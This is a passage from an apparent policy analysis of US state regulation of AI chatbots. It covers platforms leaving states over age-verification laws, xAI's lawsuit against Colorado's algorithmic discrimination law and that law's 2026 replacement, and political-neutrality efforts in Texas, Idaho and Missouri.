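Florida's law originally exempted any company that owned a theme park, so companies such as Disney avoided it without suing. Florida repealed the exemption in 2022 during a political dispute with Disney, which shows that such an exemption can be less secure than a court order.

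### Exit under age-verification laws

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023. Pornhub, the best-known site, complied by using the state's digital driver's license, and its owner, Aylo, said that traffic from Louisiana fell by about 80%. When Utah's law took effect that May, Pornhub blocked access from the whole state. It blocked Mississippi and Virginia that summer, and by early 2025 it had blocked more than fifteen states.

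In Texas, Aylo and an industry group sued first and won an order blocking the age checks. The Fifth Circuit reversed that part of the order in March 2024, and Pornhub left Texas a week later. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3 in June 2025. In Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, Mike Masnick complains that most of the internet industry stayed out of the case because it did not want to defend pornography. The ruling still affected other companies. In June 2026, another federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media.

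Courts have been less willing to let states control content. In July 2026, a court blocked a Texas law that requires platforms to monitor and filter material (Calvert, 2026, *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*).

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the pornography laws by comparing Google searches in states that had passed them with searches in a weighted mix of other states chosen to match their earlier trends. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not check ages rose by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 23.6%. The results suggest that many users moved to a site that ignored the law, but they can't show how many people got around a block because they measure searches, not visits.

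The earlier formula helps explain why Pornhub left. Checking ages in one state costs *F* + *qsR*, where *F* is now the cost of the age-check system, and leaving costs *sR*, the revenue from that state. If *q*, the share of business lost, is 0.8, as Aylo's figure implies, age checks pay only when *F* is less than a fifth of the state's revenue. If a fraction *v* of the blocked users return through VPNs, leaving costs only (1 − *v*)*sR*, and age checks pay only when

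**F < (1 − q − v)sR**

With *q* at 0.8, leaving would be the better choice if one fifth of users returned, even if the checks were free. Aylo has an interest in showing that these laws fail, so its figure may be too high. A general-purpose chatbot would probably lose far fewer users to an age check, which makes leaving less attractive for its developer.

Bluesky, a small social network, blocked access from Mississippi on August 22, 2025, saying it lacked the staff and money to build the system that state law required. The law required social networks to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for minors, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. NetChoice had challenged the law and a district court had blocked it, but the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. On August 14, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce the law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh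 thought it was probably unconstitutional.

Bluesky accepted some age checks. It stayed in South Dakota and Wyoming, where it could use an outside verification service, and had already introduced checks in Britain for adult material and some features. Mississippi required age checks for all users before they could read anything, and Bluesky could not afford to wait for a court to rule. Much larger companies remained in the state while their trade association continued the lawsuit.

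Bluesky also ran into technical problems when it blocked access in Mississippi. The block cut off some people outside the state because their mobile carriers routed traffic through Mississippi. It applied only to Bluesky's own app, so people in the state could still reach the network through apps made by others. Similarly, if an AI developer withdrew its chatbot from a state, people there could still use the underlying model if other companies offered products built on it.

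## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and the xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court in Denver to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The platforms that sued Texas and Florida had used a free speech argument to defend their decisions about other people's posts, and xAI used the same argument to defend the way it trains its chatbot, Grok. xAI was the first developer to tell a court that a state law would change its model's values. Colorado replaced the law five weeks after the filing, before the court had ruled.

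### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision significantly affects a Colorado resident's access to education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price they pay for them. A substantial factor included "any use" of a system to generate content used as a basis for the decision. The law could therefore apply to a model that summarized résumés, even if a manager chose whom to hire.

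The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "unlawful" meant that a developer did not have to eliminate every gap between groups, because a disparate impact is not always illegal. Under federal employment law, for example, an employer can defend a test that screens out more women than men by showing that the job requires it.

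Developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. This duty extended only to a system's "intended and contracted uses". If a developer met the law's other requirements and followed any rules from the attorney general, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. The main requirements were to:

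- give deployers a summary of the training data, the known risks of discrimination, and the steps taken to test for and reduce them;
- publish a statement on how it managed those risks;
- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had caused discrimination or probably had.

Deployers had their own duty of care. They also had to assess each system every year, give people reasons for adverse decisions, and offer them a chance to appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts (2026).

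The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This exemption later became central to the lawsuit. A university could, for example, use a model to find promising students in towns from which it rarely receives applications. The exemption did not mention favoring those students once they had applied, and other civil rights laws would still have governed admissions decisions.

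Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but objected that it regulated results "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. At a special session that month, legislators considered replacing most of the law with lighter disclosure rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators could agree only to delay the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

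### What xAI argued

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) runs to 75 pages and makes six claims. Its free speech argument is that every stage of building a model, from choosing training data to drafting the system prompt, involves a judgment about what a good answer looks like. One developer might reward bluntness on political topics, while another penalizes anything that seems insensitive. xAI says it designed Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". It argues that these choices are expression, like the platforms' ranking of posts in *Moody*, so a state may not make the company replace them with its own.

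The complaint illustrates this with basketball. Suppose a model's training has linked the Denver player Nikola Jokić to the sport with a strength of 0.6, and the Oklahoma City player Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with a strength of 0.3. The model names Jokić when asked for the best player. A developer in Oklahoma City could train it further on text that favors Gilgeous-Alexander, which could raise his figure to 0.9 and make him the answer. Real models spread such associations across many numbers instead of storing one for each pair of words, but further training can change their answers in this way.

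xAI also relied on its users' right to receive information. It predicted that they would get only "government-approved, sanitized versions" of Grok's answers. In its view, the diversity exemption also showed that Colorado was taking sides, because the law penalized some differences between groups and permitted others.

The remaining claims concern disclosure, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection:

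- **Disclosure:** xAI would have to describe its model using a definition of discrimination that it rejects. Colorado could test models itself and publish the results.
- **Commerce:** The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI could face liability if a clinic in another state used Grok in treating a visitor from Denver. The company also said it would have to "alter its products nationwide".
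- **Vagueness:** The law did not define "reasonable care" or "historical discrimination". xAI asked whether the latter included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century.
- **Equal protection:** A developer could avoid liability by building a system to increase diversity, while one that ignored race would face full enforcement.

These claims vary in strength. Courts have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for generations, but "historical discrimination" is much harder to define. The equal protection claim reads the exemption too broadly. The exemption applied only when a system's sole purpose was to expand a pool, so a general-purpose model like Grok could hardly qualify.

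The free speech claim depends on which activity the law regulated. When a bank uses Grok to score a loan application, the score is part of a business decision. The Supreme Court has said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without counting as a regulation of speech. By the same reasoning, Colorado could regulate a discriminatory loan score. But the state had also placed a duty on the company that designed the model, which applied well before any bank used it, and courts have not settled whether such a duty regulates speech.

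### Would xAI have had to retrain Grok?

The scope of Colorado's law suggests that xAI could have complied by doing much less than retraining Grok. If the law had required retraining, a state with less than 2% of the country's population would have changed the model for everyone.

The law mostly did not cover ordinary conversations with chatbots. It excluded chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations, as long as their use policy banned discriminatory or harmful content and they did not play a substantial part in a consequential decision. Asking Grok about gun control or affirmative action would not have made it subject to the law. xAI's consumer terms already prohibited people from using Grok to make high-stakes automated decisions about credit, jobs, housing or insurance, so xAI could argue that these were not intended or contracted uses.

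xAI's business products were more exposed. Their terms did not expressly prohibit such decisions, and the company said that customers in fields such as health care and legal services used Grok to help make important ones. xAI builds its business products and its public chatbot on the same model. If it had retrained that model to improve hiring decisions, the public chatbot would have changed too.

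In its complaint, xAI asserts that every way of complying would alter the model's training data, internal structure or fine-tuning (the complaint's term for post-training). But the same paragraph points to an alternative by citing work by Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic on reducing bias by changing the prompt. Elsewhere xAI says more cautiously that it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok. It predicts a "significant economic and engineering investment" if it had to retrain the model, but gives no figure.

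xAI could have written a separate system prompt for hiring and lending, tested the results and warned customers about uses for which Grok was unsuitable. It could also have extended its consumer ban on high-stakes decisions to business customers, though it would then have lost some of them.

A Colorado-only version would have worked better for some decisions than for others. A bank considers each loan separately, so it could use that version only for applicants who lived in Colorado. An employer filling one job has to rank applicants from Colorado and Ohio together and cannot do that fairly with two different systems, so Colorado's rule would in practice have governed the whole search. The law could therefore have affected people in other states even if xAI never retrained its model.

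The earlier formula also gives reason to doubt that xAI would have changed Grok nationwide. If Colorado provides about 2% of xAI's revenue, the company would accept a nationwide change only if it cost less than 2% of revenue. If it cost more, xAI would do better to build a separate version for Colorado or stop doing business there. The more the law would have damaged Grok, the less likely xAI would have been to make the change nationwide.

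A judge would probably have wanted evidence on these points. In March 2026, xAI failed to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge in that case criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

### The Justice Department's theory

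The Justice Department joined the Colorado case on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI.

The Justice Department argued that Colorado was compelling intentional discrimination to prevent unintentional discrimination. According to its reasoning, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, deployers had to monitor their systems' results and correct any risk of unlawful disparities, even though no court had found a violation. The department argued that because some gaps between groups will always appear, deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared, and "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance. It also objected that the diversity exemption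 allowed some forms of discrimination.

A 2009 Supreme Court decision, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, supports part of this argument. New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Court ruled that the city had unlawfully discriminated against the successful candidates, most of whom were white, because it lacked strong evidence that it would lose such a lawsuit. The case shows that fear of liability can lead an employer to make decisions based on race. However, the Court applied federal employment law and did not decide the constitutional question the Justice Department raised in Colorado.

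An employer that finds a gap has other ways to respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model recommends interviews for 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Federal agencies have long treated a figure below 80% as a rough warning sign of disparate impact. The employer could:

- lower the passing score for women until the rates match, which would be intentional discrimination (federal law has banned such adjustments to employment test scores since 1991);
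- stop marking applicants down for career breaks, if these turn out to be a poor guide to performance, and apply the same new standard to everyone;
- keep the penalty for career breaks and show that the job requires it.

The Justice Department assumes that employers would choose the first response. Colorado's law did not require that response, and it left the other two open because it covered only "unlawful" impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing cases, but it warned that they could lead to racial quotas and said that courts should favor race-neutral remedies. The ruling suggests that states can address disparate impact without compelling discrimination.

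The theory is more plausible for a language model than for a simple scoring formula. An employer can delete a factor such as career breaks from a formula, but a language model that reads résumés has no separate setting for them. Its developer may have to train it toward different results and could overcorrect. In its complaint, xAI cites Tamkin and colleagues' finding that Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, favored women and nonwhite people in some simulated decisions.

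Even so, training against bias does not have to favor any group. The complaint describes a method in which developers take a training sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" and add a copy with "she". If the method works, the model associates engineering less closely with men. An applicant's sex should then have less effect on the model's output, which is the opposite of what the Justice Department fears.

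### The stay and the repeal

Colorado joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause rather than defending the law in court. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on April 27. His order bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. It also covers any law passed in that year's legislative session to replace the 2024 act. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

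Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. Its main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also introduced the 2024 law, and several Republicans cosponsored the new bill.

Lawyers give different accounts of why the state retreated. Holland & Knight (2026) connects the new law to months of legal and political pressure. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) credits several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses, some of which warned that technology companies would avoid Colorado.

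The dates suggest that xAI's lawsuit sped up the change but did not start it. On March 17, about three weeks before xAI sued, a working group convened by Polis published a draft that dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's support for it then put more pressure on legislators to act as the end of their session and the law's June 30 start date approached.

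Because Colorado never enforced the 2024 law, nobody knows how developers would have complied with it. xAI might have retrained Grok, changed a prompt, restricted its business customers or left the state. The case provides evidence about lawsuits and political pressure, but not about whether a small state's law would have changed a national model.

There is also some doubt about whether the old law formally took effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) write that it will not, but the new act's repeal takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so the old duties may technically have applied from June 30, 2026. This made little practical difference because the court had barred enforcement and, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), Weiser had said he would not enforce the original law that summer.

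### What starts in January 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with rules on notice, correction and human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that the rules apply when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers.

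| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Information for deployers | Training data, discrimination risks, tests and corrections | Training data, known limits and instructions for use |
| Reports to the public and the attorney general | Developers must report on discrimination risks | No such reports |
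| Deployers' assessments | At least once a year | None, but deployers must keep records for three years |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Chatbots outside the law | Use policy must ban discriminatory or harmful content | Use policy must ban use in consequential decisions, and nobody may market or intend the chatbot for them |

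The change to the chatbot exclusion matters most for a model's values. Under the 2024 law, a developer could keep a chatbot outside the rules partly by prohibiting certain content, which gave it a reason to restrict what the chatbot said. Under the 2026 law, the developer has to restrict how people use the chatbot instead. xAI's consumer terms already include such a restriction. A developer can now keep a public chatbot outside the law through its contracts and marketing, without changing the chatbot's answers.

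Developers that sell models for hiring or lending still have a reason to test for bias. A person who suffers discrimination can sue a developer under Colorado's existing laws if the deployer used the product as intended and the product materially influenced the decision. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer cannot shift its liability to an employer.

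Colorado therefore still regulates the effects of AI wherever its existing laws cover disparate impact, but it has dropped the separate duty to anticipate and reduce the risk of discrimination. Developers can decide more freely how much to test, but they may be liable if they test too little.

xAI's lawsuit remains open. The docket on November 16, 2026, showed no answer from Colorado and no request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. If they became final that day, xAI would have until January 29 to file its request. Enforcement would then have to wait for a ruling, and the order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI.

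xAI will also have a weaker case against the new law. The duty that it said would change Grok's answers is gone, and so is the diversity exemption. It can still argue that the rules on information for deployers compel speech, but it failed to win an early order against California's similar rules on training data.

### Executive Order 14365 and federal preemption

Executive Order 14365 named Colorado's act as an example of the state laws it opposed. Barnes & Thornburg (2026) see the intervention in Colorado as consistent with the order and with the legislative framework the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. Weiser criticized the 2024 law himself but said he would challenge the order if the administration used it to withhold money from Colorado.

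The order directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules but exempt lawful state rules on child safety and on what AI systems state governments buy. A condition like Idaho's could therefore survive under the administration's plan, although Idaho's would have affected a model's political answers more directly than Colorado's law did.

The Federal Trade Commission's proposal of July 1, 2026, instead bases its case for preemption on the federal ban on deception. The agency reasons that users expect a model to answer as accurately as it can, so a developer that secretly steers the answers to satisfy a state law may deceive them. A state law that required such steering would then conflict with the ban, and federal law would prevail.

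If disclosing adjustments is enough to avoid a charge of deception, as Reed Smith believes, a developer could obey both state and federal law by disclosing them, which weakens the case for preemption. Courts usually find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

Colorado's 2024 law required developers to publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination. The FTC might not have considered a website notice prominent enough, but the notice would have weakened the claim that Colorado was forcing developers to deceive people. xAI challenged that same requirement as compelled speech, which puts its argument in tension with the agency's.

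The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November 2026, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center disputes that the agency can preempt state laws. Most of Colorado's new act would probably survive the leading House bill, H.R. 9925, because the bill spares rules for deployers, and the act requires deployers to provide the notices, corrections and human reviews. The bill would be more likely to preempt the requirement that developers give deployers information.

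### Disparate impact rules that remain

Colorado's retreat did not end the regulation of AI by its effects. Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, so state rules now matter more. The main ones apply existing civil rights law to automated tools:

- **California:** Employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems. A court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years.
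- **Illinois:** Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that "has the effect of" discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion. They also may not use zip codes as a substitute for a protected trait.
- **New Jersey:** Rules adopted in December 2025 explain how disparate impact law applies in areas such as employment, housing and lending, including when a business relies on an automated tool.

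Colorado also kept a 2021 law on insurance, which restricts the use of algorithms and outside consumer data that unfairly disadvantage protected groups.

These rules mostly regulate the business that makes the decision, so they affect developers through the test results and guarantees that customers request. A developer could meet much of that demand with one carefully tested hiring product. Texas requires proof of intent to discriminate, but it does not forbid employers from checking results by sex or replacing a poor proxy. The same product could therefore be legal in Texas, California, Illinois and New Jersey.

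The Justice Department's theory could leave an employer in Illinois liable both for a disparate impact and for correcting it, if courts decided that the correction was itself intentional discrimination. Rules without a diversity exemption would be harder to challenge than Colorado's, because the department would have to rely entirely on its claim that deployers will adjust results by race or sex.

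## Demands for political neutrality in Texas, Idaho and Missouri

Colorado's 2024 law directed developers to prevent unequal results, and the Trump administration objected that the law would make models biased. Republican officials in Texas, Idaho and Missouri have tried to directly stop political bias in models. Texas legislators considered a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination" by AI systems, the Idaho House voted to restrict which models state agencies could use, and Missouri's attorney general threatened four companies over their chatbots' opinions of Donald Trump. None of these efforts has yet created a binding rule on a model's political opinions.

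### The first Texas bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas House, wanted to write an AI law that other conservative states could copy, "a red state model". Capriglione had studied AI policy in a working group with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). Colorado's law grew out of the same group's work. The Texas bill went through four main versions in about six months:

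| Version | Discrimination | Political viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 1709, December 2024 | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care to prevent it | No ban on viewpoint discrimination |
| House Bill 149, March 2025 | Ban on intentional discrimination only | Ban on intentional viewpoint discrimination |
| Committee version, April 2025 | Same ban, with an exemption for insurers covered by insurance law | Same ban, with an exception for speech that breaks a company's terms of service |
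| Signed act, June 2025 | Same ban and insurance exemption, with a further exemption for banks that follow banking law | Ban on systems whose sole intent is to impair constitutional rights |

House Bill 1709 resembled Colorado's law. The text on file with the Texas Legislature included similar reports for deployers and yearly assessments. A developer that had reason to believe a system broke the rules had to correct the problem immediately, withdrawing the system if necessary.

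The bill covered fewer systems than Colorado's. It exempted small businesses, and it counted a system as a "substantial factor" in a decision only if the system was likely to change the outcome and carried more weight than any other factor. The bill would probably not have covered a model that only summarized résumés. It also dropped the words "treatment or impact" from an earlier draft and referred only to "unlawful discrimination". Whether a plaintiff had to prove intent would have depended on the civil rights law that applied.

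These concessions did not satisfy free-market groups. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* quotes their complaint that the bill was a "blue-state model that hampers innovation". Businesses called its duties vague and too broad. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) notes that the legislature cut the bill back after President Trump issued an order in January 2025 against burdensome rules for AI developers. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on algorithmic discrimination in spring 2025.

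### The ban on political viewpoint discrimination

In March 2025 Capriglione replaced the bill with House Bill 149, which kept the name but removed the duty of reasonable care and the yearly assessments. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) explains that the new bill left discriminatory effects to existing laws and did not require anyone to check for them.

The Texas bill also added a ban on political viewpoint discrimination. The version on file with the Texas Legislature defined this as "the intentional limitation of a person's ability to express or receive" other people's expression, "based solely on the person's political beliefs, opinions, or affiliation". The bill barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally caused such discrimination, and barred online services from using AI to block, demonetize or "debank" users because of their political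 speech. The rule for online services resembled HB 20, the state's social media law, but applied regardless of how many users a service had.

The definition dealt with people's ability to speak and to hear one another, so it fit a social network better than a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot writes a speech in favor of gun control for one user but refuses to write one against it for another. The refusal arguably limits the second user's expression because of a political opinion. Refusing both requests would treat the two users alike, and a chatbot that tells a user it supports gun control expresses an opinion without stopping anyone from speaking. The ban would therefore have affected a model's refusals more than its opinions, and a developer could have reduced its risk by making the model refuse political requests from everyone.

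Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, told Pluribus News that the Supreme Court had "more or less" rejected such rules on content moderation. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute praised the rewrite overall but thought these provisions raised "red flags".

Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, told legislators that the bill was inconsistent because it treated political viewpoint as a protected class while accepting that disparate impact alone does not prove discrimination. Both rules required intent, so they were less inconsistent than the group claimed. Its argument that the ban expanded discrimination law was stronger, since federal civil rights laws generally do not stop private companies from treating people differently because of their politics.

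A House committee weakened the ban in April. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* lists the kinds of speech the ban no longer protected, including anything that violated a developer's or deployer's public terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a platform could have prohibited an opinion in its terms and continued to remove posts that expressed it. The committee's text was broader in another respect. The Texas Legislature's copy bars the use of AI on an online service to intentionally "block" or "ban" an individual, without specifying that the reason must be political.

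The House removed the whole section later that month. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows that members adopted amendments from Capriglione on April 22 and 23. One amendment, as the Texas Legislature published it, replaced the section with a rule against developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the U.S. Constitution.

This rule has little effect on a chatbot's politics. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private company's chatbot does not normally violate anyone's constitutional rights by favoring a party. Even a developer that wanted to silence conservatives could argue that this was not its sole intent because it also wanted to make money. Under the final act, the rule does not create or expand any constitutional right.

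### What the signed act says about intent

When Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In a message attached to the signed text, Abbott told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if the ban passed. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

The act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a ...". A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent, but it can count as evidence. If a landlord's screening tool rejected most Muslim applicants, the rejection rate alone would not prove a violation. If investigators also found a message in which the landlord asked the developer to screen Muslims out, the message and the rate together would probably prove one.

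The word "unlawfully" ties the rule to discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits. The act therefore mainly adds an enforcer and new penalties, rather than banning new kinds of discrimination. It also leaves other laws in place, so a Texas employer can still face a disparate impact claim under federal employment law.

Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and companies first get 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation can bring a penalty of up to $40,000 a day.

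Developers have a defense if someone else uses their system in a prohibited way, or if they discover a violation through their own testing. Without the testing defense, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to measure results by race or sex, because the figures could help the state prove its case.

After a complaint, the attorney general can also demand high-level descriptions of a system's training data, outputs, performance measures and safeguards. A developer can answer without changing its model. Its main task under the act is to keep evidence of why it made its design choices, and it can use the same model in Texas as elsewhere.

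### The federal order that Idaho copied

Idaho legislators took much of their language from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed similar conditions in a bill, H.R. 5315:

- **Truth-seeking:** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
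- **Ideological neutrality:** The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favor "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, specifications or test results. Where practicable, the order directs agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

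In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. As StateScoop reports, they must get "sufficient information" from vendors to judge whether a model meets the two conditions. Vendors normally have to provide:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of how they trained and tested the model and what its limits are;
- instructions for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

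Agencies can ask for more, such as details of post-training or the results of bias tests. The guidance does not set a minimum score for models. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that the guidance "leaves a lot to individual agencies". A developer can therefore meet much of the order with paperwork and give every customer the same documents.

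Federal agencies also have far more buying power than Idaho. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defense contract worth up to $200 million, while the contract that prompted Idaho's bill was worth about $1 million a year. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not cover all of this defense work, but the difference in contract size still gives developers reason to pay more attention to the federal government than to Idaho. If a developer adjusted its national model to satisfy the federal government, a state with the same conditions would get that model without bargaining for it.

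### Idaho's House Bill 687

The Idaho bill began when a resident told State Representative John Shirts that the corrections department did business with Recidiviz, a criminal-justice data firm. Shirts found a page on the firm's website where it called equity "core" to its mission, and decided that the state should not be paying for such work.

The corrections department used Recidiviz mainly to organize its data and to alert probation officers when, for example, someone was due for a home visit. Both the department and the company said that most of these tools did not use AI. Recidiviz had inspired the bill, but the bill covered only language models, so it would not have applied to most of what the state was buying from the company.

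House Bill 687 listed more than two dozen unwelcome concepts, including "critical theory", "social justice", "patriarchy", "neopronouns" and "allyship", along with "any other related formulation" of them. Anex-Ries pointed out that a law cannot consistently demand neutrality and single out particular viewpoints as unwelcome. Some items, such as disparate impact, were also ordinary legal terms that a state lawyer might ask a model to explain, so agencies would have had to decide when an explanation became advocacy.

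At a hearing, Shirts's fellow Republicans asked how the state would apply the bill:

- Ben Fuhriman asked how an agency would know whether a model met the conditions, and what would happen if a model changed over time or its developer got a new owner.
- Steve Tanner asked whether the industry had a standard for detecting DEI in a model.
- David Leavitt asked how the state could examine a model whose developer kept its code secret.

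Shirts told Leavitt, "I don't foresee that as a problem", and suggested that the contracting process would answer Fuhriman's concerns. Fuhriman and Tanner voted for the bill anyway, while Leavitt voted against it. Shirts mainly wanted the state to be able to break a contract and charge the vendor for a replacement if it later discovered DEI in a product, a more modest aim than the bill's wording suggests.

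The bill would have taken effect without a transition period and applied even to free tools. Anex-Ries expected many agencies to respond by barring staff from using any AI. Shirts thought this unlikely but did not explain why.

Mountain States Policy Center's *Can government mandate “unbiased AI”?* criticized the bill from the right. The think tank objected that vendors would have to reveal development and training methods that many regard as trade secrets. It also predicted that small developers would avoid Idaho because they could not afford lawyers to interpret the bill's vague terms. That would have left more of the state's business to the large technology companies that worried the bill's supporters.

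The think tank also warned that Idaho might be compelling speech by making vendors redesign their products around the state's preferences. Idaho could reply that it was choosing what to buy, which governments have wide freedom to do. Its position would have been weaker if it had required a developer to change the model it sold to everyone else. The phrase "developed and implemented" suggested such a requirement, because most developers build one model for all their customers.

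According to the Idaho Legislature's history of the bill, a committee introduced it on February 16, 2026, and the House passed it 56 to 11 on March 2, with three members absent. The next day it went to the Senate's State Affairs Committee, which took no recorded action. The Senate has since ended its session, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bills*, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

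Recidiviz had meanwhile removed its DEI page and all other mentions of DEI from its website. StateScoop suggests that Shirts's inquiry may have been the reason, but the company did not answer questions about it, and many firms made similar changes after Trump returned to office. The change applied to all of the more than a dozen states that use the company's software. Rewriting a website is easy, so even a small customer's objection can be enough to change it for everyone. The changes to the website do not show that the company also changed its software.

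### Purchasing terms in other states

StateScoop's *Banning ‘woke’ AI in Idaho* described the bill as unique while the legislature was considering it. Other states had mostly used their power over government AI for different purposes. In March 2025, Kentucky's legislature passed a bill that required agencies to manage the risks of AI and to tell people when it affected a decision about them. Iowa, New York, South Dakota, Texas and Virginia had by then banned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, from government devices. Those bans were based on where the product came from, so New York and Texas, which disagree about much else in technology policy, could both adopt one without agreeing on what a chatbot should say.

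Among Democratic-led states, California has come closest to opposing Idaho's approach. Governor Newsom's March 2026 order would have vendors explain how they guard against biased models and civil rights violations. The order is only a plan for new contracting rules, so nobody can yet compare California's final terms with the federal ones.

A vendor could probably satisfy both California and the federal government with the same test. It could give a model pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and check whether the scores differ. California could treat equal scores as evidence that the vendor protects civil rights, and a federal agency could treat them as evidence that the model favors no group.

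The vendor would have to describe the test carefully. A federal official might see an ideological judgment if the vendor told California that it trained the model to "advance equity". If it told the federal government that it had removed all attention to race, California officials might doubt that it looked for bias at all. "We test whether names affect scores" is accurate and should be acceptable to both. Purchasing terms like these are therefore more likely to change a vendor's documents than its model, at least while neither government sets its own passing score.

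### Missouri's letters about a ranking

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded neutrality without a new law or a state contract. In July 2025 he objected to chatbots' answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." His office called the answers "deeply misleading" because Trump had moved the U.S. embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and helped bring about the Abraham Accords, which established relations between Israel and several Arab countries.

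The letters suggested that the companies had broken consumer protection law by falsely advertising neutrality. They also warned that the companies might lose a federal "safe harbor" that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

The complaint had several weaknesses:

- Bailey's office wrote to four companies, but its press release says that only three chatbots, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, ranked Trump last. It does not say how Microsoft's Copilot ranked him.
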